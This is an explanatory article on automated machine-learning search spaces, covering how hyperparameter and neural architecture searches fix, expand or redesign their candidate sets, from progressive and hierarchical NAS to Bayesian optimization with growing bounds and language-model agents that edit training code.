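# Search procedures that expand or redesign their own search spaces

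## What is a search space, and what do people fix when they write one?

Automated machine learning uses software to make design decisions that people building machine-learning models would otherwise make by hand. The software usually picks a candidate design, trains a model with it, scores the result and picks again. The set of candidates it can pick from is its *search space*, which in most of the field's work people write down before the search starts. Some procedures also widen or restructure the set, or write new parts of it, while they run. The most recent of these rely on language models that edit training code.

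Most of the decisions concern either hyperparameters or architecture. A *hyperparameter* is a setting chosen before training rather than learned from the data. A common example is the learning rate, which controls how much the model's internal numbers change at each training step. An *architecture* is the structure of a neural network, meaning how many layers it has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. Automated search over hyperparameters is called hyperparameter optimization (HPO), and automated search over architectures is called neural architecture search (NAS). The two categories overlap, since the number of layers can count as either a hyperparameter or part of the architecture.

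Architectures are built from *primitives*, basic operations such as an addition or a convolution (a small filter that slides across an image). Whoever writes the search space chooses how basic the primitives are. White, Safari and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey *Neural Architecture Search* that in nearly all popular search spaces, a primitive consists of three steps, and the search can change only the middle one.

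### Space, strategy and evaluator

Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in an earlier survey also titled *Neural Architecture Search*, divided an automated search into three parts, and researchers still use this division. The search space determines which candidates the search can represent. The *search strategy* picks the next candidate to try. The *evaluator*, which they call the performance estimation strategy, trains or runs the candidate and returns its score.

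Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, write the whole problem in one line:

minimize f(λ) = M(A(D, λ), V) over all λ in Λ

Here Λ is the search space and λ is one candidate from it. The learning algorithm A produces a model from training data D and the settings λ, and M measures that model's error on separate validation data V. A is the slow part, because every evaluation of f includes a complete training run. In an example from Franceschi and colleagues, training ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, on a small standard dataset takes more than two hours on a rented cloud machine. A search strategy therefore has to find a good candidate after trying only a small part of the space.

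### A space of 24 candidates

Suppose someone wants to tune a small network and writes down four learning rates (0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001) and three depths (two, four or eight layers). Any learning rate may go with any depth, so the space has 4 × 3 = 12 candidates. Adding a choice between two optimizers (the procedures that use the model's errors to adjust it) doubles the space to 24. Each further choice multiplies the total, so ten settings with four options each give 1,048,576 candidates. At two hours each, one machine would need about 240 years to try them all.

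Multiplication overstates the count when one choice matters only for some values of another. Suppose the first optimizer has an extra setting with two values and the second does not. There are then 24 candidates with the first optimizer and 12 with the second, or 36 in all, whereas multiplying all the choices gives 48. Jastrzębski, de Laroussilhe and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search Over a Graph Search Space*, objected to search spaces written as a flat list because the program has to pick settings for optimizers it will not use. *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (2023) has another example of a conditional setting, an option for a network's third layer, which does not exist if the network has only two.

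People often use "search space" for two different things, and the small example shows the difference. Suppose a program starts with the 12 candidates that use the first optimizer, and its rules tell it to add the second optimizer if ten trials bring no improvement. The *working space* is the set of candidates that the search is considering at a given moment, and it grows from 12 to 24 when the program adds the second optimizer. The *reachable space* is every candidate that the program's rules would ever let it consider, and it was 24 from the beginning. If the programmer stops the run and types in a third optimizer, a person has enlarged the reachable space to 36.

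A reachable space can be infinite even though its rule fits on one line. In a toy problem, Jastrzębski and colleagues gave a search a single decision to repeat, either adding a layer or stopping. The conventional version of the same problem was a list of 20 such decisions, which caps the network at 20 layers. The loop has no cap. (For their test on real images they put one back, at six.)

Spaces in actual use are finite but far too large to list by hand. White and colleagues give the size of NAS-Bench-101, a standard benchmark space, as 423,624 architectures, and that of the well-known DARTS space as about 10^18. NASNet, an influential space for image recognition, has about 10^35. It was defined by a template with 40 slots, each with a short menu of building blocks and connections, and a fixed outer frame in which copies of the filled-in template are stacked. People chose every candidate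 in NASNet in advance only in the sense that they chose the menus and the frame.

### What people fix

A recent experiment shows all the decisions behind a classical search. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tuned the training script of a small language model. The script comes from *autoresearch*, a 2026 program by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent, a language model working in a loop, edits a training script, runs experiments, reads the results and keeps the changes that improve the score. Ferreira and colleagues also turned the script into an ordinary search space so that conventional algorithms could tune it.

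| What someone must fix | What it settles | In the study by Ferreira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Which settings or building blocks appear at all | 14 settings, including depth, batch size and four learning rates |
| Ranges | Which values each option may take | Depth from 4 to 24; one of the learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2; six attention patterns |
| Rules of combination | Which values may occur together | Any value with any other, even if the resulting model does not fit in memory |
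| Evaluator | How a candidate gets its score | Five minutes of training on one GPU, then a measure of prediction error on held-out text |
| Budget | When the search stops | 24 hours of training time per run, with three runs per method |
| Strategy | Which candidate comes next | Nine methods in competition, eight of them confined to this space |

The choice of options and ranges can matter as much as the search that follows. Franceschi and colleagues discuss a 2015 experiment in which Yogatama and co-workers tuned logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell favourable product reviews from unfavourable ones. It reached 91.56% accuracy, compared with 91.58% and 92.22% for two neural networks of a type that was then state of the art. Franceschi and colleagues attribute this partly to the search space, which included the choice of text features that other researchers had fixed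 beforehand. Yogatama's group also used judgement in choosing the ranges, limiting one setting to values between 10^-5 and 10^5 although any non-negative number would have been valid.

Building expert knowledge into a search space makes the search easier but also limits what it can find. Elsken and colleagues doubted that NAS would substantially outperform existing designs for image classification, because researchers had modelled the search spaces on hand-made networks and the search could not produce fundamentally different ones. Consistent with this concern, White and colleagues report that architectures in the DARTS space perform so similarly that sophisticated search strategies do only marginally better than the average of randomly sampled architectures.

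People can automate any row of the table and set the others themselves. Ferreira and colleagues automated the choice of options with a small program that read the training script and collected every top-level constant whose name was in capital letters. This gave the 14 settings, and they then set the ranges by hand. Even the automatic step depended on a human decision, since whoever wrote the script had chosen which constants to put in capitals. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) have a language model write the building blocks and leave the search to a conventional algorithm. A model that predicts a network's accuracy before training has finished can also replace part of the evaluator. Revising a space partway through is not new. Franceschi and colleagues describe users who run a coarse search, look at the results, move the bounds by hand and run it again.

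### How the standard strategies choose

The simplest strategy that researchers take seriously is *random search*, which draws candidates independently from a fixed distribution. If a share p of the space is good, K draws hit the good part at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1/8, 23 draws give a 95% chance, whether the space has 24 candidates or 10^35. Random search is therefore hard to beat in spaces that experts have filled with strong designs. In one comparison that Elsken and colleagues cite, random search reached about 4% error on a standard image benchmark, compared with about 3.5% for two much more elaborate strategies.

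Other strategies use the scores of earlier trials. *Bayesian optimization* uses them to fit a surrogate model, a fast statistical substitute for the evaluator that predicts a candidate's score and how uncertain the prediction is. It then tries a candidate that looks either promising or informative.

The *tree-structured Parzen estimator* (TPE) is a variant of this. It splits past trials into the best few (say, the top 15%) and the rest, estimates each group's distribution over the space, and proposes candidates that are much more likely under the first distribution than the second. The "tree" in the name refers to the conditional settings that TPE can handle.

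*CMA-ES* (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws batches of candidates from a bell-shaped probability distribution over the numerical settings. After each batch, it moves the distribution's centre towards the better candidates and stretches the distribution in the directions where they lie.

These methods are still in everyday use, though some are decades old. Learning from earlier trials clearly helps in the 14-setting space, where many combinations crash because the model is too big for the GPU's memory. In Ferreira and colleagues' runs, random search lost 56% of its trials to these crashes, while CMA-ES and TPE, which learn from earlier trials, lost 16% and 11%.

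Two methods are common in architecture search. *Regularized evolution* keeps a population of architectures, copies a good one with a small random change, trains the copy, and then discards the oldest member of the population, even if it has the best score. *Weight sharing* reduces the compute needed to evaluate candidates. Researchers train one oversized network, the supernet, that contains every candidate. Each candidate can then get a first score using the supernet's weights, without being trained separately. Researchers have long disputed whether the shared weights rank candidates in the right order, and there is published evidence on both sides. Elsken and colleagues add that weight sharing restricts the search space, because the search can only return parts of a supernet that someone defined beforehand.

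The other strategies, as people normally set them up, also change only how likely each candidate is to be tried, not which candidates exist.

All of them also share a weakness, *overfitting to validation data*. A search that compares many candidates on the same held-out examples tends to favour some that suit those examples by luck. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) measured this effect in several large collections of published tuning runs. For each run, they took the finally chosen setting's error on fresh data and subtracted the lowest such error among all the settings that had ranked first at some point in the run. After excluding runs in which tuning had achieved almost nothing, they found that the difference was zero in about 60% of cases. In about 10%, the chosen setting did worse on fresh data than the default or the first one tried.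 The runs used random search or a fixed grid, so the effect occurs even with simple search strategies.

### Why the boundary matters

When people write the options, the ranges and the rules for combining them, the search can reasonably be seen as a bounded tool. It may return a learning rate nobody had thought to try, but if it was given two kinds of optimizer and no way to make a third, it cannot return a new kind. This description fits TPE on 14 settings well enough. It could also separate ordinary tuning from AI systems that improve AI, a distinction regulators may want to draw.

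The search space may no longer be fixed in advance once the searcher can add candidates of its own. Ferreira and colleagues list nine methods and label the search space of eight "fixed" and that of the ninth, an agent that edits the training script directly, "unconstrained". The ninth method had the same 24-hour budget and measure of error as the others, but nobody had written down its options or their ranges. The candidates it could try depended on what code the language model could write.

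## What do progressive and hierarchical searches add as they run?

Search programs were expanding the spaces they searched well before language models could edit training code. Three methods from image recognition do this in different ways. One extends small designs into larger ones, another builds components and uses them as operations in bigger designs, and a third starts with a small share of its options and adds the rest a few at a time. In all three, people supplied every primitive before the run began.

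### Larger cells, one block at a time

Liu, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Neural Architecture Search*, looked for a good *cell*, a small network repeated several times within a fixed outer structure to make a full image classifier. A cell has up to five blocks. Each block takes two inputs, applies one operation to each and adds the results. The eight operations are five kinds of convolution, two kinds of pooling (which summarises neighbouring values, for instance by taking their maximum) and the identity, which passes its input unchanged. A block's inputs can come from either of the two preceding cells or from any earlier block in the same cell.

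The first block therefore has two possible sources and eight possible operations for each input, so there are 2² × 8² = 256 one-block cells. Every further block adds one more source for the blocks after it:

| Block added | Sources per input | Ways to fill the block | Cells of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 256 | 256 |
| 2 | 3 | 576 | 147,456 |
| 3 | 4 | 1,024 | about 1.5 × 10^8 |
| 4 | 5 | 1,600 | about 2.4 × 10^11 |
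| 5 | 6 | 2,304 | about 5.6 × 10^14 |

Many of these descriptions produce the same network. Swapping the two halves of a block doesn't change their sum, and each half has 16 possible settings, so only 16 × 17 / 2 = 136 of the one-block cells are distinct. Liu, Zoph and colleagues estimate that there are about 10^12 distinct cells with five blocks.

The search then goes through these steps:

1. Train a small network from each of the 136 one-block cells and measure its accuracy on held-out images.
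2. Fit a predictor that estimates accuracy from a cell's description, without training the cell.
3. Attach every possible next block to each cell that is still in the running, and let the predictor score the results.
4. Train the 256 cells with the highest predicted scores, refit the predictor with the new data, and return to step 3 until the cells have five blocks.

This comes to 136 + 4 × 256 = 1,160 trained networks. In the last round the predictor scores 256 × 2,304 = 589,824 five-block cells, or about one in a billion of the total.

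The program limits cells to five blocks from the start, so the reachable space always contains all 5.6 × 10^14 cells and only the working space grows. The search cannot try five-block cells until its fifth round, and then only those that extend a four-block cell it has kept, whereas an ordinary search of the same cells could try a five-block cell first. Starting with small cells helps because they train faster and the predictor only has to score cells slightly larger than those it was trained on.

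Even that small step is difficult. In a separate test on randomly chosen cells, the predictor was trained on one-block cells and ranked two-block cells. The correlation between its ranking and the true one was only 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The correlation was about 0.5 for later steps.

The search still did well with this weak guide. Liu, Zoph and colleagues compared it with an earlier reinforcement-learning method, in which a network writes cell descriptions and learns from the accuracy each one achieves. Both methods searched the same set of cells, and each was run five times. The reinforcement-learning method had to train 5,808 networks, five times as many, to find a cell as good as the best of the 1,160 trained by progressive search. It used about eight times as much computation in total, because it also retrains its 250 best candidates at length before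 choosing one. When the measure was the average of the best 25 cells instead of the single best, it needed 3.2 times as many networks. Progressive search also clearly beat a random sample of 6,000 five-block cells.

The paper also reports that its final network matched the 3.41% error of the published NASNet-A on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs in ten classes), after a search that used 21 times less compute. But the two searches covered different spaces, and the team advised caution about such comparisons.

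Some later progressive methods expand one part of the search space while shrinking another. *Progressive Differentiable Architecture Search* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2019) builds on DARTS, which mixes all the candidate operations in one network and learns a weight for each. This takes so much memory that DARTS searches with a network of eight cells, although the finished network has 20. A cell that suits a shallow network may not suit a deep one, so Chen and colleagues deepened the search network in three stages, from 5 cells to 11 and then 17. To fit the deeper networks in memory, they cut the operations on each connection from eight to five and then three, dropping those with the lowest weights. The resulting cell had an error of 2.50% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.76% for the better version of DARTS, and the search took about seven hours on one GPU. People chose the depth schedule, and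 the search cannot restore an operation it has dropped.

People can also write the stages out one by one. In *NepScript Genesis* (2026), a project on generating handwritten Devanagari digits, the progressive search draws four random candidates from a conservative space, five from a moderate one and six from an aggressive one, with all three spaces fully defined before the run.

### Components that become operations

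In *Hierarchical Representations for Efficient Architecture Search* (Liu, Simonyan and colleagues, 2017), the search builds its own components from six supplied primitives: three kinds of convolution, two kinds of pooling and the identity. It connects the primitives into small graphs called *motifs*, which then serve as the operations of a larger graph.

The paper's own illustration, which a later survey, *Spiking Neural Network Architecture Search* (2025), reproduces, uses three primitives: a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution and a 3×3 max-pooling. A simple motif, M, combines them using three points. The 3×3 convolution leads from the first point to the second, and the 1×1 convolution leads from the second to the third. The pooling goes straight from the first to the third, where the two results are stacked together.

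On the upper level, M is a single operation that the search can choose, just as the 3×3 convolution was on the lower level. A larger graph might use M to connect its first point to its second and its second to its third, and use another motif to connect the first directly to the third. If the search then replaces the max-pooling inside M with average-pooling, the network changes in both places where M occurs.

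The actual experiment used six motifs with four points each and one upper graph with five points. Four points allow six connections, and each connection can hold any of the six primitives or nothing, so there are 7^6 = 117,649 ways to write a motif. The upper graph has ten connections, each of which can hold any of the six motifs or nothing. Together, the motifs and the upper graph involve 46 decisions with seven options each, which gives about 7 × 10^38 descriptions, though many describe equivalent networks.

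An evolutionary search explores this space by picking a good candidate, choosing a random connection on either level and changing what is there. The upper graph's options therefore change during the run, because they are the six motifs the candidate currently contains. The primitives and the numbers of levels, motifs and points stay the same, so the reachable space is again complete from the start.

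Liu, Simonyan and colleagues also tried random search, with these error rates:

| Search over hierarchical designs | Candidates | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a random architecture) | 1 | 4.21% ± 0.11 | 21.5% |
| Random search | 200 | 4.04% ± 0.2 | 20.4% |
| Random search | 7,000 | 3.91% ± 0.15 | 21.0% |
| Evolution | 7,000 | 3.75% ± 0.12 | 20.3% |

ImageNet is a much larger collection, with over a million training photographs. The ± figures show how much the error varied when the team trained the same architecture five times.

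Evolution did slightly better than random search. With the same number of candidates, its lead on CIFAR-10 was 0.16 percentage points, about the size of the variation between training runs. On ImageNet, random search did worse with 7,000 candidates than with 200, so small differences there may not mean much either. The 200-candidate random search took one hour on 200 GPUs, while evolution took a day and a half. The good results seem to come mostly from the search space, as the team argued, since a network drawn from it at random was already within half a percentage point of the best result on CIFAR-10.

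The evidence that reusable motifs helped comes mainly from the long evolutionary runs. The team ran the same evolution on a flat graph of 11 points, built directly from primitives. It reached 3.92%, or 4.17% when they limited the networks to about as many parameters as the hierarchical ones. With only 200 random candidates, the flat and hierarchical designs performed about equally (4.02% and 4.04%). In the best design, the upper graph used only four of its six motifs and relied mainly on two of those.

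White and colleagues describe a later hierarchical space, from 2021, that is built recursively, so even the number of levels can vary. This makes it similar to the grammars used in program search. They write that hierarchical spaces allow more varied designs and often make searches more efficient, but can be harder to implement and to search.

In the *elasticAI.explorer* framework (2026), users write the composites themselves. They define a sequence of blocks once, such as a convolution followed by an activation and pooling, and can then use it elsewhere as a single operation. Jeong and colleagues have a language model write whole blocks, because when they tried making every operation a separate choice, the space grew to as many as 10^90 configurations.

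### Options held back

A larger space may contain better designs, but Ci, Lin and colleagues (2020) found in *Evolving Search Space for Neural Architecture Search* that searching a very large space directly worked badly. Their space offered 27 operations for each layer, when recent methods often used fewer than ten. Fifteen were *depthwise* convolutions of different sizes and widths, which filter each channel of the image separately. Six were dilated convolutions, which leave gaps between the pixels they read. The other six split a square filter into a row and a column.

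The researchers tried four existing methods on this space: DARTS, One-Shot, SPOS and ProxylessNAS. One-Shot and SPOS train a supernet, the shared network that contains all the candidates, by activating randomly chosen parts of it. ProxylessNAS learns which operations to prefer and gradually narrows the choice. The last row of the table shows the researchers' own method, Neural Search-space Evolution (NSE).

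| Method | Operations per layer | GPU-hours | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 27 | about 27,000 needed | none; too expensive |
| SPOS | 27 | not given | none; supernet stuck at 1% |
| One-Shot | 27 | 4,000 | 73.5% |
| ProxylessNAS | 27 | 4,000 | 74.5% |
| ProxylessNAS | 6, drawn at random | 2,200 | 74.2% (average of three runs) |
| ProxylessNAS | 6, chosen by people | 200, on a faster GPU | 74.6% |
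| NSE | 27, five at a time | 4,000 | 75.0% (average of final designs) |

Only ProxylessNAS allows a direct comparison of large and small spaces. With 27 operations it did 0.1 points worse than with six chosen by people, and it took many times as much computation. That difference is too small to show that the larger space made the result worse, but the extra operations plainly didn't help. The larger space did beat random sets of six, so small spaces are not better in themselves, and the advantage came from people's choice of which six to include. In the same experiment, the other three methods could not handle the large space within a reasonable compute budget.

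Ci and colleagues also compared the spaces without running a search. From each space, they drew 20 architectures that needed similar amounts of computation and trained them briefly. A subset of nine operations common in other work gave clearly better architectures overall than the full space did. The best architecture in the full space may have been better than the best in the subset, but good ones were rarer.

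NSE keeps the large pool but shows the search only a small part of it at a time:

1. For each of the network's 22 layers, draw K operations at random from the pool. In the main experiment K was 5.
2. Train a supernet on these, and drop operations that seem to contribute little. A layer may use several operations side by side.
3. Score about 2,000 sampled architectures with the supernet's weights, and find the *Pareto front*, the architectures for which no alternative is both cheaper and more accurate. Keep every operation that occurs in at least one of them.
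4. Refill each layer to five with operations not yet tried there, reset all the weights and go back to step 2.

The run ends when some layer has too few untried operations left for a refill. Layers keep different numbers of operations, so one runs out before the others, and the search leaves part of the pool untried.

The working space holds at most about 10^33 architectures at any one time, since each layer can use any combination of its five operations. The whole space holds an estimated 10^110. Over successive rounds, replacing weak options with new ones improved both the working space and the architectures found in it. Starting with nine operations per layer instead of five gave worse results, even though the nine included the original five.

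The best design from the 27 operations reached 75.3% accuracy on ImageNet. The team then supplied a second pool, with variants of the depthwise convolutions, and ran three more rounds, which raised accuracy to 75.5%. The headline result of 77.3% also uses a different activation function, an added module that reweights channels, and training settings borrowed from another network, EfficientNet. Most of the improvement over 75.3% therefore came with changes that people made outside the search.

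A second experiment is a better test of the method. It used a pool of 19 operations from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. NSE found a network with 77.9% accuracy that ran in 8.9 milliseconds. The earlier paper's network, from the same space, had 77.5% accuracy and ran in 10.3 milliseconds.

### Networks that grow without a preset size

All of these searches limit the size of a design. *AutoGrow* (Wen, Chen and Yan, 2019) removed the limit on depth, which makes the reachable space infinite. It starts with an image classifier that has one block in each of its sections and trains it for a few epochs (passes through the training data). It then adds a block to one section, trains again, adds a block to the next section, and so on. A section stops growing when accuracy has improved by less than 0.05 percentage points over a longer stretch of training. People designed the starting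 network and the block that the program repeats.

Where the program stops in this infinite space depends heavily on the number of epochs between additions. With 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, the three sections had 6, 5 and 3 blocks, and the network reached 92.95% accuracy. With three epochs, each section had 42 blocks, and accuracy was 94.27%. With one epoch, the sections had 77, 76 and 76 blocks, and accuracy was 94.30%. Going from three epochs to one nearly doubled the depth but raised accuracy by only 0.03 points, so it is hard to say that the program discovered the right depth for the data.

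The type of network may be part of the explanation. Most of Wen and colleagues' networks were residual networks, in which shortcuts carry the signal around each block. Removing one block from such a network usually barely changes its accuracy. The Growing Wiki's *When to grow?*, part of a website accompanying a 2026 survey of growing networks, suggests that adding residual layers may be rather like adding models to a committee. It also cautions that it is unclear how far findings about added layers apply to other kinds of growth.

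Growth sometimes stops too early. *Neural Architecture Search by Estimation of Network Structure Distributions* (Muravev, Raitoharju and Gabbouj, 2021) represents the working space as a table of probabilities, with a row for each layer and a column for each of ten layer types. One of these types is the identity, which leaves its input unchanged. The search starts with five rows. In each round it samples 1,000 networks from the table, trains them briefly, recalculates the probabilities from the best 100 and adds one or two rows, up to a limit of 16 layers.

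The basic version stalled at ten real layers, although its rules allowed deeper networks, because the new rows kept settling on the identity. Muravev and colleagues traced this to their evaluator, which trained each candidate for only 20 epochs. Such brief training favours small networks that learn quickly, so the extra layers looked useless. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the basic search reached 74.8%, no better than the best of 1,000 random 16-layer networks (75.0%). Accuracy rose to 77.3% when the program occasionally inverted the probabilities, so that previously likely types became unlikely.

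A search can also enlarge a network as more labeled data arrives. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Active Learning with a Neural Architecture Search*, studied active learning, in which a program repeatedly chooses which images people should label next. They began with a small network because a large one tends to overfit when few labels exist. After each batch of labels, their program compares the current network with two slightly larger ones and keeps the best of the three. It did better than fixed architectures on three image datasets. The candidates form a grid, and people set the largest network in it at the start.

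A broader family of methods enlarges a single network while it trains, usually by adding neurons or layers. The Growing Wiki gives two common motives for this, reducing the compute needed for training and finding a model just large enough for the task. *Growing Networks with Autonomous Pruning* (2026) describes a method that alternates between adding and removing connections. According to *Topological derivative approach for deep neural network architecture adaptation* (2025), most research on when and where to add capacity concerns width rather than depth. Initial experiments in *Growing with Experience* (2025) suggest that adding layers gradually can also help in reinforcement learning.

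*ROOTS* (Jin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) adds channels to a network's blocks during training, while the block types and depth stay fixed. People set the total budget of arithmetic operations, and the program uses it in 100 equal steps. The program estimates how much the existing channels in each block have contributed to the fall in training error. Once per epoch, it adds channels to the block where the contribution per channel, multiplied by the number of new channels the budget allows, is largest. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the grown network reached 67.4% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for the standard widths and 66.4% when the program chose blocks at random.

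Florido Gomez and Rivaud (2026), in *CAGE-NAS*, concentrate on when to grow. Their program works out how the network's outputs would ideally change to reduce the error, then finds the closest change that small adjustments to the current weights can produce. If g is the achievable change and r the ideal one, training continues as long as

‖g − r‖ / ‖g‖ < 1/2

When no available g meets this condition, the program adds a neuron that initially leaves the network's outputs unchanged. In each of four runs on an artificial problem with a limit of 600 parameters, the final network ranked above the 99.8th percentile in a comparison of 76,646 architectures that fit the limit. The program had not listed these architectures in advance, but all of them had exactly three hidden layers. The computation needed for the check also grows quickly with network size.

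### Where the primitives come from

Results from one automated search can influence the primitives of the next, though in these cases people made the changes. The reinforcement-learning search that Liu, Zoph and colleagues used for comparison originally had 13 operations. They removed the ones it had never chosen, which left eight. For the same reason, they also dropped one of the two ways to combine a block's halves.

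A search can sometimes combine its primitives into a substitute for one that isn't on its list. Liu, Simonyan and colleagues left large convolutions out of their six primitives because a chain of 3×3 convolutions can cover a larger area, and several convolutions side by side can act as a wider one. Their search could therefore assemble something similar to a 5×5 convolution, but not an operation that no combination of the six can express.

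Starting with more primitives lets a search express more combinations, but the space soon becomes too large to cover. *On the Architectural Complexity of Neural Networks* (2026) reports on networks built from operations that combine several arrays of numbers at once. There are thousands of distinct operations on three arrays and tens of thousands on four. The project could only sample the possible architectures, and released 3,028 models.

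Most of NSE's 27 operations came from published networks. Ci and colleagues included the dilated convolutions, which earlier work had found inefficient, to test whether the search could handle them, and it rarely kept them. They said an advantage of their method is that people can keep adding newly published operations to the pool without restarting the search from scratch.

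## Can an algorithm choose the ranges and options of a search?

A search can't return a setting that its space leaves out. *Bayesian optimization on amortized search space* (2026), which deals with tuning a system for an individual patient, splits the loss from a restricted space into two parts. Let U(x) be the true quality of setting x. The best setting anywhere is x\*, the best one inside the space M is x\*_M, and the search returns x̂. Then

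U(x\*) − U(x̂) = [U(x\*) − U(x\*_M)] + [U(x\*_M) − U(x̂)]

The first bracketed term is the *search-space bias*, which more trials inside M cannot reduce. The second is the *optimization error*, which tends to grow when the same number of trials must cover a larger space.

Some conventional methods, which use no language models, try to balance these two losses automatically. They either adjust the ranges of numerical settings during the search or redesign whole sets of architectures.

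### When the best setting lies outside the box

People usually give each numerical setting a lower and an upper bound, so the search space is a box. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Fully Parameter-Free Stochastic Optimization* that typical bounds for a learning rate are 10^-5 and 10^1, and that no theory supports them.

The bounds on a search can exclude better settings. *Optimization of Transferable Interatomic Potentials for Glasses toward Experimental Properties* (2025) describes a search for the parameters of a model of the forces between atoms. The search kept choosing values at the edge of the allowed ranges, so the researchers widened the ranges by hand. They found better parameters, but the search converged more slowly. In *Example-driven Parametrisations for Bayesian Shape Optimisation* (2026), widening the ranges from one to three standard deviations on either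 side markedly improved the final result, because the wider ranges admitted more extreme shapes.

The box also influences where a search looks. Bayesian optimization often tries settings whose predicted scores are uncertain. *Understanding Hidden Spatial Preferences in Bayesian Optimization* (Bånkestad, 2026) showed that this uncertainty is typically larger near the faces, edges and corners of the box, so the search unintentionally favours those places.

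Removing the box altogether doesn't work for the most common version of the method. Its statistical model is a *Gaussian process*, which treats the unknown score f as a random function. A formula called the *kernel* states how closely the scores of two settings are related, depending on the distance between them. From the trials so far, the model computes a predicted score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting x. A common rule, GP-UCB, then tries the setting with the highest *upper confidence bound*:

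UCB(x) = μ(x) + √β · σ(x)

The number β sets how much weight the search gives to uncertainty. The data contain no information about settings far from those already tried, so there μ returns to its starting value of zero, σ rises to its maximum, θ, and the bound approaches √β · θ. Without a box, the bound may therefore be higher at an infinite distance than at any nearby setting, and the rule then cannot propose a sensible next trial.

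### Expanding the box when little is left to gain

*Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Search Space* (Ha, Rana and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that starts with a box that may not contain the best setting and lets the program enlarge it. Some earlier methods doubled the volume of the box at regular intervals, so someone had to choose the interval. Ha and colleagues use the model to derive when to expand the box and by how much.

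The program expands the box once at the start. After that, it computes a limit on how much it could still gain inside the current box:

r = (highest UCB in the box) − (highest LCB among the settings tried) + 1/t²

LCB is the lower confidence bound, μ(x) − √β · σ(x), and t is the number of trials since the last expansion. When r falls to a chosen tolerance ε or below, the program expands the box again.

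Suppose the score is accuracy and ε is 0.02. After 20 trials, the highest UCB is 0.953 and the highest LCB is 0.930, so r = 0.023 + 0.0025 = 0.0255 and the search stays in the box. Five trials later, the highest UCB has fallen to 0.945. Now r = 0.015 + 0.0016 = 0.0166, which is below ε, so the program expands the box.

The new box extends a distance d_ε beyond the outermost settings tried so far. Ha and colleagues choose d_ε so that at any greater distance from the data, the UCB is within ε/2 of its faraway value. The size of the expansion therefore depends on how quickly the kernel fades. For the popular squared-exponential kernel, the relation between two settings drops to a small value γ at the distance

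l · √(2 ln(θ²/γ))

where l is the kernel's length scale. If l is one power of ten, θ is 1 and γ is 0.01, the distance is about three powers of ten. A search that had tried learning rates from 10^-4 to 10^-2 would then extend its range to roughly 10^-7 to 10^1.

Ha and colleagues prove that after a finite number of trials, with probability at least 1 − δ,

f(x_max) − f(x_suggest) ≤ ε

Here x_max is the best setting anywhere and x_suggest is the program's recommendation. The theorem doesn't say how many trials this takes, and it rests on several assumptions:

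- The best setting is at a finite location.
- The score function is a random draw from a Gaussian process whose mean is zero and whose kernel is known.
- The kernel fades to zero with distance, and very steep changes in the score are improbable.
- β follows a formula that depends on the number of settings and the size of the box.

The guarantee doesn't strictly cover the reported experiments, which depart from these conditions. The team estimated the kernel from the data, and divided β by five because its theoretical value is overly cautious.

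The method still worked well in practice. One test tuned the learning rate and two penalties on large weights for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The initial box was placed at random and covered a fifth of each setting's full range, or 0.8% of the total volume. The method reached 97.8% accuracy after 12 trials, while the seven other methods needed more than 24. All eight methods tuned the settings on the same test images used to measure the reported accuracy, so the absolute figures are probably a little too high.

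### Slow growth without a limit

Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Sub-linear Regret Bounds for Bayesian Optimisation in Unknown Search Spaces*, objected that this guarantee covers only an approximate optimum and gives no rate of progress. Their program, HuBO, expands the box a little at every trial. If the original side length is b − a, trial t adds (b − a) · t^α to it, half at each end. The exponent α is negative, so the additions shrink. After t trials the side length is

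(b − a) · (1 + 1^α + 2^α + … + t^α)

Shrinking additions can still sum to infinity. With α = −1, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … and its terms can be grouped:

1 + 1/2 + (1/3 + 1/4) + (1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) + …

The two terms in the first bracket are each at least 1/4, so together they come to at least 1/2. The four terms in the next are each at least 1/8, which again gives at least 1/2. There is always another such group, so the sum passes any limit. If α is between −1 and 0, every term is at least as large as before and the sum is infinite too. If α is below −1, it converges. With α = −2 the sum never exceeds π²/6, about 1.645, and the box never grows beyond 2.645 times its original side:

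| Trials | Side length, α = −2 | Side length, α = −1 | Side length, α = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.63 | 6.19 | 19.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.64 | 10.8 | 199.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.64 | 15.4 | 1,999.5 |

With α of at least −1, the box therefore eventually contains any finite setting.

Growth must also be slow enough for the search to keep up. Tran-The and colleagues measure this with *regret*, the score lost by trying x_t instead of the best setting x\*. The total after T trials is

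R_T = [f(x\*) − f(x_1)] + … + [f(x\*) − f(x_T)]

If R_T grows more slowly than T, it is *sub-linear*, and the average regret R_T/T falls towards zero. The best setting tried so far then gets arbitrarily close to the optimum in score. For d settings and the squared-exponential kernel, the team proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, R_T grows no faster than

T^(((α + 1)d + 1)/2)

The bound's exponent depends on the volume of the box. Each side grows roughly as T^(α+1), so the volume grows as T^((α+1)d), and the bound is the square root of the product of T and that volume. The bound is therefore sub-linear in T if α < −1 + 1/d.

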